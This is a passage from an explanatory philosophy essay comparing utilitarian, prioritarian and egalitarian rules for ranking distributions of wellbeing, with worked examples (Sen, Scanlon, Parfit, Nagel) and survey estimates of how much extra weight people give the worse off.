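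Critics of the fourth step, including Amartya Sen, accept expected utility but deny that utility must rise in proportion to wellbeing. A cautious chooser might prefer a certain life at 5 to an even chance of 0 or 10. If utility is the square root of wellbeing, the certain life scores 2.24 and the gamble 1.58. Averaging these utilities over everyone's position gives the square-root rule, which ranks B first, so the veil argument now supports prioritarianism. To get the sum, Harsanyi's defenders must claim that an even chance of doubling one's wellbeing or losing all of it is exactly as good as keeping what one has. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk grant that this looks implausible at first. They reply that the rest of the argument requires everyone to have the same attitude to risk, and that neutrality stands out because it favours neither caution nor risk-seeking. This reason is weak, since everyone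 could also share a mild caution.

Another difficulty is that the chooser has to place all the possible lives on one scale, which again requires comparisons between people. *Extending the Original Position* (Hammond, 2013) connects this problem with a critique by the economist Prasanta Pattanaik. To address it, Hammond proposes letting the chooser also pick the probability of becoming each person, because those choices would reveal how the chooser compares one person's levels and gains with another's. The veil then gives the comparisons a precise form, but they are still the chooser's own.

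The most sweeping response in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is to deny that the veil of ignorance is the right test. A gambler can reasonably accept one terrible life among a million good ones because the gambler will almost certainly live a good one, but the person who actually lives the terrible life never had that chance.

### The larger gain wins

A second argument for the sum starts from a principle called Difference Comparison and doesn't rely on a veil of ignorance or probabilities. Suppose one person is better off in the first of two outcomes, another is better off in the second, and nobody else is affected. Under this principle, the better outcome is the one in which the person with more at stake is better off, and if the stakes are equal, the outcomes are equally good. According to the encyclopedia, this principle, together with anonymity and strong Pareto, implies the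 utilitarian rule.

The proof moves wellbeing between two people at a time. When one person loses exactly what another gains, the principle ranks the result as neither better nor worse. In option A, (1, 4, 9, 10), moving 4 units from the fourth person to the first gives (5, 4, 9, 6). Moving 1 unit from the third person to the first and 2 from the third to the second then puts everyone at 6, which is exactly as good as A. The same method turns option B into an equally good outcome with everyone at 5.75. By Pareto, everyone at 6 is better than everyone at 5.75, so A is better than B. The argument works for any two lists.

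Unlike the derivation from limited information, this argument allows levels of wellbeing to be compared but assumes that they don't matter. That is why it won't persuade many doubters. Moving 4 units from somebody at 10 to somebody at 1 is an improvement under the Pigou-Dalton principle but makes no difference under Difference Comparison, so a prioritarian would reject Difference Comparison from the start. The proof does show, however, that anyone who thinks the larger gain should win whenever two people's interests conflict is also committed, given Pareto, to a verdict on every conflict between one person and a million.

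### Why the sum favours the poor

The utilitarian rule gives poor people no extra weight, but it usually favours them when there is money to distribute, because each extra pound raises their wellbeing more. Economists often model this by making wellbeing rise with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 pounds a year adds as much as going from 100,000 to 200,000. The effect of one more pound is proportional to 1 divided by income, so a pound is worth ten times as much to somebody on 10,000 as to somebody on 100,000.

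Redistribution can therefore raise total wellbeing even if much of the money is lost along the way. If a government takes 1,000 pounds from the richer of these two people, total wellbeing rises as long as a little over 100 pounds reaches the poorer one. If everyone had the same curve and redistribution cost nothing, total wellbeing would be highest when incomes were equal.

Utilitarians and prioritarians can agree on all of this. In *Relative Priority*, Buchak quotes Derek Parfit's comparison of the two views: resources have diminishing marginal utility, and utility has diminishing moral importance. Utilitarians accept the first claim, which describes how money affects people's wellbeing, but reject the second, which is a moral claim. A prioritarian who adopts the logarithmic curve discounts a rich person's extra pound twice, because it adds less wellbeing and because that wellbeing matters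 less.

Utilitarian protection of the poor thus depends on diminishing returns, which other resources may not have. Reichlin (2021), in *Prioritarianism in Health-Care*, reports that the utilitarian philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö thinks medical resources do not have diminishing returns and sometimes show the reverse. An hour of therapy may do more for a mildly ill patient than for a severely ill one, and a health service that maximises the sum would then treat the mildly ill patient first.

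### People who get less out of money

Even with money, the protection requires that people have similar curves. In *On Economic Inequality* (1973), Sen imagined a disabled person who gets half as much wellbeing from any given income as somebody else. Suppose the disabled person, Ada, and the other person, Ben, have 30,000 pounds to share. Ben's wellbeing is the natural logarithm of his income in thousands of pounds, and Ada's is half the natural logarithm of hers.

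The sum is highest when the last pound adds as much to Ada's wellbeing as to Ben's. At the same income, Ada gains half as much from her last pound as Ben does from his, so their gains are equal only when Ben has twice as much money.

| Division | Ada's income | Ben's income | Ada's wellbeing | Ben's wellbeing | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum | 10,000 | 20,000 | 1.15 | 3.00 | 4.15 |
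| Equal incomes | 15,000 | 15,000 | 1.35 | 2.71 | 4.06 |
| Leximin | 25,000 | 5,000 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 3.22 |

At equal incomes, Ada is already far worse off than Ben. The utilitarian rule requires moving a third of her money to him. Sen proposed an axiom that rules this out, which says that a person who is worse off than another at any given level of income should not receive a smaller share of income.

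Not every disability leads to this result. If Ada must spend 5,000 pounds on equipment and care before money does her any good, and benefits as much as Ben from any money beyond that, maximising the sum gives her 17,500 pounds and him 12,500. If her disability instead makes everything cost her twice as much, the two get equal shares, because on a logarithmic curve doubling all prices lowers her wellbeing without changing how much another pound adds to it. Under the utilitarian rule, being badly off affects a person's share only if it changes how much another pound would add to their wellbeing.

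A utilitarian can reply that leximin (the last row of the table) raises Ada's wellbeing by 0.46 compared with the first row but lowers Ben's by 1.39, three times as much. Tännsjö calls people in Ada's position under such a rule "utility thieves", because they may absorb everything that others have without becoming much happier. The reply is weaker against milder alternatives such as equal incomes, which would lower the sum by less than 0.1.

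Utilitarians can also cite Abba Lerner's 1944 argument that a government which can't tell who benefits most from money will do best, on average, by dividing it equally. This helps people who benefit less from money if the government can't identify them, but the authorities often know who is disabled.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick described a utility monster, the opposite of a utility thief. It gains far more from other people's sacrifices than they lose, so maximizing the sum seems to require that everyone give up everything to feed it. Diminishing returns reduce this problem but don't remove it. If the monster's wellbeing is a hundred times the logarithm of its income, and it shares a budget with a hundred people like Ben, the highest sum gives the monster half of the money. Nozick's own monster doesn't have diminishing returns and would take much more. The philosopher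 Jake Nebel points out that Harsanyi's premises don't establish that such a monster could exist, because this also requires something like wellbeing without an upper limit. A limit would eventually stop the monster's gains, though a very high one would stop them late.

### Many small gains against one grave loss

Ada and the monster each gain an unusual amount. T. M. Scanlon's example in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) involves ordinary people, but a great many of them. Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. Equipment has crushed his hand, and he is getting extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by shutting down the transmitter for fifteen minutes, which would interrupt a World Cup match for its viewers. The match has an hour left, and his injury won't get worse if he waits.

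Suppose the extra hour of pain lowers Jones's wellbeing from 2 to 1, and an interruption lowers each viewer's by 0.0001. If more than 10,000 people are watching, the sum is higher when he is left there. Scanlon thought the size of the audience should make no difference. In his theory, an action has to be justifiable to each person separately, and no single viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as Jones's.

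Difference Comparison leads to the utilitarian answer through steps that each seem harmless. With 20,000 viewers and the match still on, moving 0.0001 from one viewer to Jones leaves the outcome just as good, because the loss equals the gain. After 10,000 such exchanges, each with a different viewer, Jones is back at 2, as if he had been rescued, and 10,000 viewers still have the full benefit of the match. This is better than a rescue, which would also leave Jones at 2 but would interrupt the match for everybody. Letting the match run is therefore better than a rescue too. To avoid this conclusion, one has to reject the equal exchanges, Pareto, or the assumption that "at least as good as" is transitive.

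Prioritarians reject the equal exchanges because each one helps somebody much worse off than the viewer who loses by it. But this only raises the number of viewers needed to outweigh Jones. If each viewer's wellbeing is 9, the square-root rule favours the match once about 25,000 are watching, and a World Cup match has millions of viewers. Reichlin holds that prioritarianism, properly understood, forbids small benefits to a crowd at the expense of a large benefit to one worse-off person. The prioritarian formula contains no such limit, so his version is a different rule. Leximin requires rescuing Jones, as long as he is worse off than every viewer.

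Some utilitarians answer that intuition is unreliable here, since nobody can picture millions of small disappointments as vividly as one man's pain. They can add that societies routinely accept a few deaths for many small conveniences, as when they set speed limits. The comparison is imperfect, because each driver bears a small risk and gets a small benefit from a faster road, while Jones is already trapped and gets nothing from the match.

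### The separateness of persons

Rawls gave the general form of this complaint in *A Theory of Justice*: "Utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons." A person can sensibly accept a painful treatment today to be healthy next year, because the same person suffers and recovers. Rawls argues that utilitarians extend this reasoning to society as a whole, letting some people bear losses so that others can gain more, even though the people who lose are not the people who gain. Reichlin similarly argues that patients may set the good periods of their own lives against the bad ones, but that a large benefit to a healthy child does nothing to make up for a sick child's suffering.

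Harsanyi's defenders can reply that his arguments start only from individuals. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that he wanted moral judgements to depend on how outcomes are for each person, with no separate interests for the state or the culture. This answers the charge that utilitarians treat society as one large organism. It doesn't answer Rawls's point, because someone can believe that only individuals matter and still be wrong about how to weigh them against each other.

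In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit questioned the distinction between persons. He argued that a person's survival consists only in physical and psychological connections, such as memory and character, which can be stronger or weaker. If a woman of eighty has little connection with the girl she once was, the boundary between two people is less special than Rawls assumed, and fairness between lives may matter less. Parfit saw that the argument could also extend fairness to choices within a life, because burdening a child to benefit the adult it will become may be more like burdening one person to benefit another.

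The most effective utilitarian reply is that every rule in this comparison sometimes leaves a loser without compensation. Leximin takes 15,000 pounds from Ben, and Ada's improvement doesn't make up for his loss, just as his pleasures wouldn't make up for hers. So the whole objection to the sum can't be that one person bears the loss while another gets the gain. Rawls's defenders have to add that a loss is easier to justify to somebody who remains well off than to somebody who is already doing badly.

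## Why should a benefit count for more when its recipient is worse off?

The philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined having to choose where to live with his two children. One is healthy and happy, and the other has a painful disability. The second child could get special treatment in the city, but the first would flourish in a suburb and gain substantially more from it than the second would gain from the city. Nagel still thought it more urgent to help the second child, though he allowed that other considerations could outweigh this urgency.

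Parfit (1995) gives a numerical example of such a choice in *Equality or Priority?*, the published text of his 1991 lecture. The last three columns apply rules from the power family.

| Move to | First child | Second child | Sum | Square roots (γ = ½) | Logarithms (γ = 1) | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 20 | 10 | 30 | 7.63 | 5.30 | −0.150 |
| Suburb | 25 | 9 | 34 | 8.00 | 5.42 | −0.151 |

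The sum favours the suburb by 4. A prioritarian rule favours the city only if

g(10) − g(9) > g(25) − g(20)

One unit for the second child then outweighs five for the first, so the unit between 9 and 10 must count more than five times as much as the average unit between 20 and 25. Neither the square root nor the logarithm is concave enough for this, so a prioritarian parent who uses either function would still move to the suburb. The power family favours the city once γ exceeds about 1.88, and the exponential family does so once β exceeds about 0.125. The threshold for γ, like any result of the power form, depends on where the scale's zero lies.

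Parfit warns that such figures look more precise than the facts they represent. But he insists that each unit is a roughly equal benefit wherever it falls, so a person who rises from 99 to 100 gains as much as one who rises from 9 to 10. Without this assumption, somebody might choose the city simply because they believed the second child would gain more there.

### Equality or a low level?

Nagel called moving to the city an egalitarian decision. Parfit saw two different reasons for it. An egalitarian, in Parfit's sense, thinks it is bad in itself that some people are worse off than others, and favours the city because moving there narrows the gap between the children from 16 to 10. On what Parfit named the Priority View, "benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are", regardless of the gap. A benefit to the second child matters more because that child is at 9, which would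 be a low level even if nobody were better off.

Parfit compared this with altitude. People high on a mountain find it harder to breathe than people lower down, but they would find it just as hard if nobody were below them. One can test which view someone holds by taking the healthy sibling out of the story and asking whether helping the other child has become less urgent. Parfit suspected that Nagel would say no, which would make Nagel a prioritarian who used the language of equality.

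The two views can also agree about people who have nothing to do with each other. In Parfit's Divided World, nobody has yet crossed the Atlantic, and neither half of humanity knows that the other exists. In the first of two possible states, half are at 100 and half at 200. In the second, everyone is at 140. The inequality can't cause envy, domination or any other effect between the halves, so an egalitarian who prefers the second state has to say that the gap is bad even though nobody could ever notice it. A prioritarian can prefer the second state because the people at 100 are at a lower level than they might have been, and the power family ranks it higher once γ exceeds about 1.17.

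Egalitarians also need a second principle, because equality alone gives no reason to prefer everyone at 20 to everyone at 10. They usually add that it is better if people are better off, and then have to balance the two principles. The Priority View already includes the claim that benefits are good, so it needs no second principle. Parfit leaves to judgement how much more a benefit counts when it goes to someone worse off.

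### Levelling down

Suppose an illness lowers the healthy child from 20 to 10 and does not affect the other. The children are now equal. Anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must say that the outcome has improved in one respect, although one child is worse off and neither is better off. Parfit called the objection to this implication the Levelling Down Objection. In his more drastic example, some people are blind, and the same view implies that blinding everyone else would be in one way a change for the better. A prioritarian sees no improvement in any respect, because nobody has benefited.

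The egalitarian philosopher Larry Temkin accepts the implication. He believes that a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is, but denies that this is a reason to blind anybody, since equality isn't all that matters. He also argues against the principle he thinks underlies the objection, that one outcome can't be better than another in any respect unless it is better for somebody. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of his counterexample, a woman can conceive now and have a child whose life is barely worth living, or wait two months and have a different child with a happy life. Having the first child seems worse, but it isn't worse for that child, who would otherwise never have lived, or for the second, who never exists and so can't be harmed.

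Temkin's example counts against the principle, but the objection can hold without it. Adler (2024), in *Narrowly person-affecting axiology*, notes that Parfit himself gave the principle less weight than the objection. People who see nothing good in blinding the sighted may be reacting to the case itself rather than applying the principle. Nils Holtug asks whether (1, 1, 5, 5) is in one respect better than (3, 7, 10, 15). Its gaps are smaller, but all four people are worse off, including the worst off, whom most people had in mind when they began to worry about distribution.

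The levelling-down objection does not challenge how every egalitarian ranks outcomes. Parfit describes moderate egalitarians, who never think levelling down is better on balance. They prefer half the population at 100 and half at 200 to everyone at 100, because the gain in wellbeing outweighs the new inequality. They can still think half at 70 and half at 200 is worse than everyone at 100, although the better-off half gains over three times what the other half loses. Moderate egalitarians may rank every outcome as a prioritarian does, in which case the objection applies only to the reasons they give.

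### One ranking, two justifications

As the four-person example showed, one can rewrite a prioritarian ranking as total wellbeing minus inequality, which makes this overlap exact. The measure of inequality used there starts from the level e at which an outcome would be equally good if everyone were at e. Strong Pareto and continuity ensure that there is exactly one such level, and that better outcomes have a higher e. Inequality is then

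total wellbeing − n × e

Measured inequality is the amount of wellbeing that a population could give up in return for perfect equality without making the outcome worse. It depends on total wellbeing and on e, the level of wellbeing that would make the outcome equally good if everyone had it. A Pigou-Dalton transfer leaves the total unchanged and raises e, so measured inequality falls, as an egalitarian would expect.

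With γ = 2, the city is as good as both children having a wellbeing of 13.33, and the suburb is as good as both having 13.24.

| Move to | Total | Inequality | Total minus inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 30 | 3.33 | 26.67 |
| Suburb | 34 | 7.53 | 26.47 |

The suburb adds 4 units of wellbeing but 4.20 of inequality, so an egalitarian parent who uses this measure also moves to the city, and we can't tell from the choice whether the parent is an egalitarian or a prioritarian. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that much of the dispute between egalitarians and prioritarians is about how to justify a ranking, not about the ranking itself, and refers readers to the economist Marc Fleurbaey's 2015 discussion of the topic.

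The reasons still matter when someone has to extend the rule. If we add a neighbour at 100 whom the move doesn't affect, measured inequality rises to 73.75 in the city and 78.14 in the suburb, but the difference still exceeds 4, as it would with a neighbour at any level. This is obvious to a prioritarian, since the neighbour has nothing at stake. An egalitarian who uses this measure has to explain why somebody who changes all the gaps can never change the decision. Many would choose a different measure instead and end up with a ranking that violates separability.

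### Conflicting claims

The arguments so far give a utilitarian no reason to move to the city. Adler tries to provide one by asking what each person could claim.

1. People have a claim to whichever outcome is better for them, and no claim if they are equally well off in both.
2. If all the claims favour one outcome, it is better. This yields the Pareto principle.
3. If two people's claims conflict and nobody else is affected, the stronger claim prevails.
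4. The strength of a claim can depend on how much the person stands to gain and on the level from which they would rise. (Adler argues separately that moral desert should play no part.)

If a transfer changes two people's wellbeing from (10, 2) to (7, 5), the first person has a claim to be at 10 instead of 7, and the second has a claim to be at 5 instead of 2. Each has 3 units at stake. Their claims might be equally strong or incomparable, or either person's might be stronger. Adler finds it most plausible that the worse-off person's claim is stronger, because he thinks that when two people would gain equally from a benefit, the worse-off one should have it. He also thinks it is arbitrary to let differences in wellbeing determine the strength of a claim while levels, which are at least as basic, can't even break a tie.

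The framework is neutral, because the same steps lead to Difference Comparison and the utilitarian sum if only the size of the gain counts. The argument therefore depends on Adler's two intuitions. A utilitarian may share neither, and can reply to the second that a comparison may be basic to measuring wellbeing without mattering morally. Adler concedes that counting equal gains equally is also plausible, mainly because of objections from risk.

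Someone who accepts the argument may still move to the suburb. The first child has a claim to rise from 20 to 25 and the second has a claim to rise from 9 to 10, but the four steps don't establish which claim is stronger. Adler describes a "weak utilitarian" rule that ranks outcomes by the sum of wellbeing and gives priority to the worse off only to break ties. This rule satisfies Pigou-Dalton and ranks the suburb higher. Continuity excludes it, but a prioritarian sum with γ close to zero satisfies continuity and also ranks the suburb higher.

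Holtug's argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises from his 2010 work, starts from the claim that value belongs to compound states. Each state consists of a person receiving an increase in wellbeing and that person being at a certain level of wellbeing. The larger the increase and the lower the level, the more valuable the state. Transferring wellbeing from a better-off person to a worse-off one therefore increases value, because the same amount of wellbeing goes to someone at a lower level.

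This explains why levelling down is in no way good, since it raises nobody's wellbeing. But it is a weak argument against utilitarians, who can accept that benefits come to people at particular levels of wellbeing and deny that the level affects a benefit's value. Holtug's premise that it does is very close to his conclusion. His later example of a child called Friedrich tests the premise more directly. Friedrich may have a bad life or a good one, and in either he enjoys the same benefit, worth 5 units to him. Holtug suggests that the benefit has more moral value in the bad life. The example involves nobody else, so a concern for equality can't be producing the intuition.

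### Equal benefits, unequal value

Friedrich's case also raises a basic objection to the Priority View. The benefit is stipulated to be worth as much to him in either life. If a unit of wellbeing is a fixed amount of what is good for a person, it seems to be worth the same however well off the recipient is, and the extra value prioritarians give to benefits for the worse off is good for nobody. Ingmar Persson argues that prioritarians are committed to such an impersonal value. If he is right, they can't object to levelling down on the ground that nothing is better unless it is better for somebody.

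Prioritarians answer that the definition fixes how much a person gains, but not how much that gain matters when it competes with another person's. Parfit's stipulation about equal units makes it possible to ask how much the gain matters as a separate question. In Adler's framework, the extra weight is the strength of one person's claim against another's. This shows that prioritarianism is coherent, but a utilitarian can still ask why anyone should believe it.

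Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a pseudonymous utilitarian blogger, argues in the essay *Egalitarianism Is False* that people mistakenly believe benefits to the worse off count for more because nobody has direct experience of units of wellbeing. They know that a first banana is worth more than a fiftieth and that money does less for the rich, and they wrongly apply this pattern to wellbeing. The essay also argues that prioritarians who reject egalitarianism must explain away the equally common feeling that inequality is bad in itself, and that their explanation will probably undermine their own intuition too.

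The first point should make anyone cautious about a strong reaction to (20, 10) and (25, 9), because it is hard to imagine a unit that never loses its value to the person who receives it. But an intuition isn't false just because it resembles a pattern in ordinary goods. The dilemma is weaker. Parfit explains egalitarian feeling by saying that people confuse equality with help for the worse off, since the two went together when past egalitarians fought over legal status or a fixed stock of resources. That would explain why people misdescribe their concern as one for equality, but it gives no reason to doubt the concern.

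### Forgotten and dreamt pleasures

Prioritarians usually apply g to whole lives, so each good thing that ever happens to a person lowers the weight given to every other good thing in their life. Bentham's Bulldog finds this absurd, because the value of a woman eating a cake would then depend on how happy she was in dreams she has forgotten, on pleasures she had in some brief existence a billion years ago, and on whether she will be happy at 83.

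The formula does have this consequence. If her life contains 16 units of wellbeing and the cake adds one, the moral score rises by 0.12 under the square-root rule. If her forgotten dreams contain another 9 units, the same cake raises it by only 0.10. Counting only remembered wellbeing would be worse, because erasing a happy memory would then increase the moral value of later pleasures. There would be a reason to erase it even if she enjoyed those pleasures no more than before.

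A prioritarian can first point out that the cake is equally good for her in either case, and that giving it to her is an improvement in both. Without risk, the lower weight makes a difference only when somebody else could have the cake, though under risk it can also affect choices that concern her alone. When somebody else could have the cake, it is less strange to consider whole lives. If one of two sick children will recover and live happily to 83 and the other will die next month, many people would give the last treat to the dying child because the other has a long, happy life ahead.

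It is harder to defend giving someone's benefits more or less weight because of forgotten dreams, but this may seem strange partly because of the theory of wellbeing being used. Someone who thinks a life goes well through friendships, achievements and satisfied desires can say that dreamt pleasures add almost nothing to it. A hedonist who adds up pleasant moments has to count them in full, and a hedonist prioritarian should probably accept that they affect how much weight a person's benefits get.

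Another option is to give priority to people who are badly off at the time, whatever the rest of their lives is like. Past dreams and future happiness then don't affect a person's priority. But this rule treats moments of one life much as it treats different people, so a benefit counts for less in a person's good year than in their bad one. Adler rejects this because he thinks gains and losses within one life should first be combined into that person's single claim.

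### Whom the rule neglects

Under a strongly prioritarian rule, a well-off person can suffer a very large loss for somebody else's small gain. At γ = 2, which is only just high enough to choose the city, the rule approves of lowering one person's wellbeing from 100 to 6 to raise another's from 2 to 3. It would still approve if the first person had started at any level above 100. When γ is above 1, g approaches a ceiling as wellbeing rises, so there may be no benefit to a single well-off person large enough to outweigh a benefit to someone worse off. Parfit says that sufficient benefits to better-off people can outweigh benefits to the worse off, but under such a rule this may require benefits to several better-off people.

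Giving priority to the worse off can also leave a well-off person in pain. Parfit imagines a choice between treating a painful illness that occasionally strikes the rich and paying for seaside holidays for an equal number of poor people. The treatment brings so little relief that everyone involved would prefer the holiday. If priority goes to those whose lives are worse overall, the holidays should be funded. Parfit thinks it "not absurd" to relieve the suffering first, but a person who does so is ranking needs by urgency and no longer applying the Priority View.

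The rule also fails people whose wellbeing is lower than the measure shows. If the second child is really at 9 but a survey puts them at 20, perhaps because they have learned to expect little, then at γ = 2 a small gain to them gets about a fifth of the weight it should have. The utilitarian sum would avoid this error as long as the survey got the size of the gain right. Adler's ranking also leaves out sentient beings other than persons, and he calls it partial because their wellbeing matters too.

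## How much extra weight should the worse off get?

Someone can accept the arguments for priority and still not know whether Nagel's family should move to the city. Parfit left the amount of extra weight to judgement. Economists have tried to make it more definite by choosing a class of functions g with one adjustable number, then asking people questions whose answers imply a value for that number.

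### Two families of weights

The power family gives a person at wellbeing level w a weight of w^(−γ), so two people's relative weights depend only on the ratio of their levels. A person at 2 outweighs a person at 8 by the same factor as a person at 20 outweighs one at 80. In the exponential family of Kolm and Pollak, the weight is proportional to e^(−βw), so relative weights depend only on the difference between the two levels.

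The power and exponential families differ in how the worse-off person's relative weight changes when everyone's wellbeing rises. Suppose two people have wellbeing levels of 2 and 8. If each gains 10, the worse-off person's relative weight falls from 4 to 1.5 in the power family with γ = 1, but stays the same in the exponential family. If both levels double instead, the relative weight stays at 4 in the power family, but rises from 1.8 to 3.3 in the exponential family with β = 0.1. Adler and Treich (2015), in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*, treat the power form as standard, although it needs a scale with a true zero.

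### The leaky bucket

In 1975 the economist Arthur Okun proposed a thought experiment that makes γ easier to interpret. Somebody carries money from a richer person to a poorer one in a leaky bucket, and the question is how much may leak before the transfer stops being worthwhile. The same question applies to wellbeing. Take a small amount from a person at level 8 and deliver a share r of it to a person at level 2. The loss has the weight 8^(−γ) and the gain counts for r × 2^(−γ), so the transfer is worthwhile if

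r ≥ (2/8)^γ

| γ | Weight at level 2 relative to level 8 | Share that must arrive | First of the four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | A |
| 0.25 | 1.4 | 71% | A |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% | B |
| 1 | 4 | 25% | D |
| 2 | 16 | 6% | D |

The formula is exact only for small transfers, because a large transfer changes both levels along the way. In the exponential family, the share is e^(−6β) for any pair 6 units apart, including this one.

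The last column refers to the four-person example, where two comparisons decide the winner. B beats A if raising someone from 1 to 2 is worth more than raising someone from 8 to 10, which is true when γ is above about 0.38. D beats B if raising someone from 2 to 3 is worth more than raising someone from 6 to 8, which is true when γ is above about 0.67. In the exponential family, the corresponding thresholds are β = 0.093 and 0.155. C never wins, since D beats it at every γ.

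The choice among these options therefore depends on whether γ is nearer to 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, but is the same whether γ is 1 or 10. In Parfit's version of Nagel's choice, however, the city is better only if γ is above about 1.88.

### Asking about wellbeing directly

In their August 2025 survey, Layard and Oparina asked 2,068 people to rate the importance of one-point gains in life satisfaction. Respondents had to treat a rise from 2 to 3 as worth 100 and give each higher step a value from 0 to 100. Layard and Oparina started at 2 because so few people report lower levels that respondents might struggle to imagine them. The first row of the table below gives the median answers. The other two rows give the weights that each family assigns at the start of a step, scaled to begin at 100.

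| Step | 2→3 | 3→4 | 4→5 | 5→6 | 6→7 | 7→8 | 8→9 | 9→10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median answer | 100 | 83 | 80 | 72 | 69 | 60 | 50 | 49 |
| Power, γ = 0.48 | 100 | 82 | 72 | 64 | 59 | 55 | 51 | 49 |
| Exponential, β = 0.1 | 100 | 90 | 82 | 74 | 67 | 61 | 55 | 50 |

Layard and Oparina fitted the power family and got a γ of 0.48, very close to the square-root rule. They illustrate its effect with two policies that cost the same, one moving 1,000 people from 2 to 3 and the other moving 1,500 people from 8 to 9. The second adds more wellbeing, but with the median weights of 100 for the worse-off group and 50 for the better-off group, the first wins by 100,000 to 75,000. At γ = 0.48, option B wins in the four-person example and Nagel's family should move to the suburb.

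The exponential curve in the last row stays closer to the median answers in the middle of the scale, so the survey gives no strong reason to prefer the power family. The choice between them matters most for people below level 2, a range the survey questions did not cover. A gain at level 0.5 counts 1.9 times as much as a gain at level 2 on the power curve, and 1.2 times as much on the exponential curve.

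Many respondents found the task hard, and their answers differed from those of people who understood it.

| Did the questions make sense? | Share of respondents | γ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (not at all) | 21% | −0.10 |
| 2 | 13% | 0.36 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.43 |
| 4 | 19% | 0.68 |
| 5 (completely) | 27% | 0.61 |

People who struggled with the question tended to give every step the same value, which pulls the estimate towards zero. Layard and Oparina therefore conclude that 0.48 may understate how much priority the public wants to give the worse off. This is plausible, but convinced utilitarians would also give every step the same value, and some of them may have told the researchers that the question made no sense.

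The estimate also varies with how satisfied respondents are with their own lives. It is 0.57 among those who rate their satisfaction at 3 or 4, and 0.14 among those who rate it at 10. Younger people favour more priority for the worse off than older people do, and people who give to charity favour more than people who don't.

### Gambling with whole lives

A different method produces much higher figures. In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) described five lives to 300 adults in the United Kingdom. The best was that of a person with a job they love and a close family, and the worst was that of a lonely person who is too ill to work. The median ratings were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. Participants then chose between two policies as if they were policymakers. One policy would give everybody the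 same life, such as the one rated 6. The other would raise most people to 8 but drop the rest to 4. The share who would drop started at one half and fell, if the participant kept refusing the second policy, to one in a million.

The share at which somebody switches shows how they weigh the step down against the step up. If a participant is indifferent when 14% of people would drop, the loss to that 14% balances the gain to the other 86%, so the step down counts about six times as much as the step up. This was the median result for each of the gambles that didn't involve death, and it corresponds to refusing when one person in five would drop but accepting when one in ten would. Overall, 87% of participants were averse to inequality in this sense. Their answers weren't significantly related to their politics.

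Each step counts several times as much as the next one up, and these ratios multiply across steps. Layard and Oparina use a ratio of 4, the median when Cooper and colleagues averaged each participant's answers. The step from 2 to 4 then counts 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times as much as the step from 8 to 10. If the lower step is worth 100, the upper one is worth about 2, or a little over 12 with other ways of combining the answers. In Layard and Oparina's own survey, it is worth more than 50. In the power family, the range from 2 to 12 corresponds to a γ of roughly 1.8 to 3.5, high enough to favour D and, for most of the range, the city.

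Cooper and colleagues also calculated how much average life satisfaction a population might give up for equality. The average in the United Kingdom was 7.45, and the median participant's choices implied that the actual distribution was no better than one in which everybody was at 5.69.

### Years of health

For health, the estimates look higher still. In *Health Inequality Aversion and Rank-Dependent Income Weights in the Netherlands*, Robson, Harlass and Brück (2026) asked 1,101 Dutch adults to choose between programmes for two groups with different life expectancies, adjusted for ill health. The median respondent was indifferent between an outcome where the groups had 81 and 65 healthy years and one where they had 77 and 66.5, and so would accept a loss of 4 years to the healthier group for a gain of 1.5 years to the other.

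This implies a γ of 5.36, far above 0.48, but it gives the worse-off group only 2.58 times the weight of the other because the groups' starting levels, 74 and 62 years, are so close together. The same γ would make a gain at level 2 on the life-satisfaction scale count about 1,700 times as much as a gain at level 8. If the researchers had counted only the years after a person's sixtieth birthday, the groups would have started at 14 and 2, and a γ of 0.49 would have produced the same weight of 2.58. A γ from one scale therefore doesn't carry over to another, and it is safer to compare the relative weights at two described levels.

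Robson and colleagues classed 73.1% of respondents as prioritarian and 8.3% as maximisers of total health. Another 1.3% followed maximin, and 13.8% would hold the healthier group back even when this did nothing for the other group. These figures suggest most people reject both the plain sum and absolute priority, at least for health. They don't show that most people hold the Priority View, because "prioritarian" here means only that a respondent's choices fit a γ above zero and below infinity. Since respondents always saw both groups, a moderate egalitarian who wanted to narrow the gap could have made the same choices.

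The percentages come from the 472 people who passed checks on how well they understood the task and whether their answers were consistent. In the full sample, the most extreme egalitarian pattern accounted for 19.8% of the classifiable answers from people who did badly on the checks, against 4.9% from those who did best. Some of the apparent support for extreme egalitarianism may therefore reflect inattention. However, the checks removed older, poorer and less educated people more often than others, and reweighting the sample can only partly correct for this.

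### Unequal incomes

Most of the older estimates concern income. Del Campo, Anthoff and Kornek, in *Inequality Aversion for Climate Policy*, collected 435 of them from 24 studies. Researchers had obtained these in several ways:

- Some ran Okun's experiment as a survey, or asked people to choose between a richer society and a more equal one.
- Some looked for the γ that would make a country's existing taxes the best available, given that high taxes discourage work.
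- Others assumed that a tax system demands an equal sacrifice of wellbeing from everyone, and worked out how fast the value of money must fall for this to be true.

Estimates based on whole tax systems or income distributions are mostly between 1 and 2. Estimates are usually below 1 when a particular person, group or country has to pay, as in a direct transfer or foreign aid.

*Preferences for Equality in Environmental Outcomes* (Cropper, Krupnick and Raich, 2016) gives an example of the low figures. It asked 913 Americans whether they would take 1,000 dollars from each household in the top 40% to give 1,000 dollars to each household in the bottom 40%. About two fifths refused, even though no money would be lost in the transfer. The others were asked again as the amount each poorer household received fell in steps to 100 dollars. The median respondent accepted a loss of about an eighth, which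 implies a γ of 0.07, and the mean accepted loss of 32% implies 0.21. Among those who called themselves extremely liberal, 88% accepted the transfer when no money was lost, compared with 16% of the extremely conservative.

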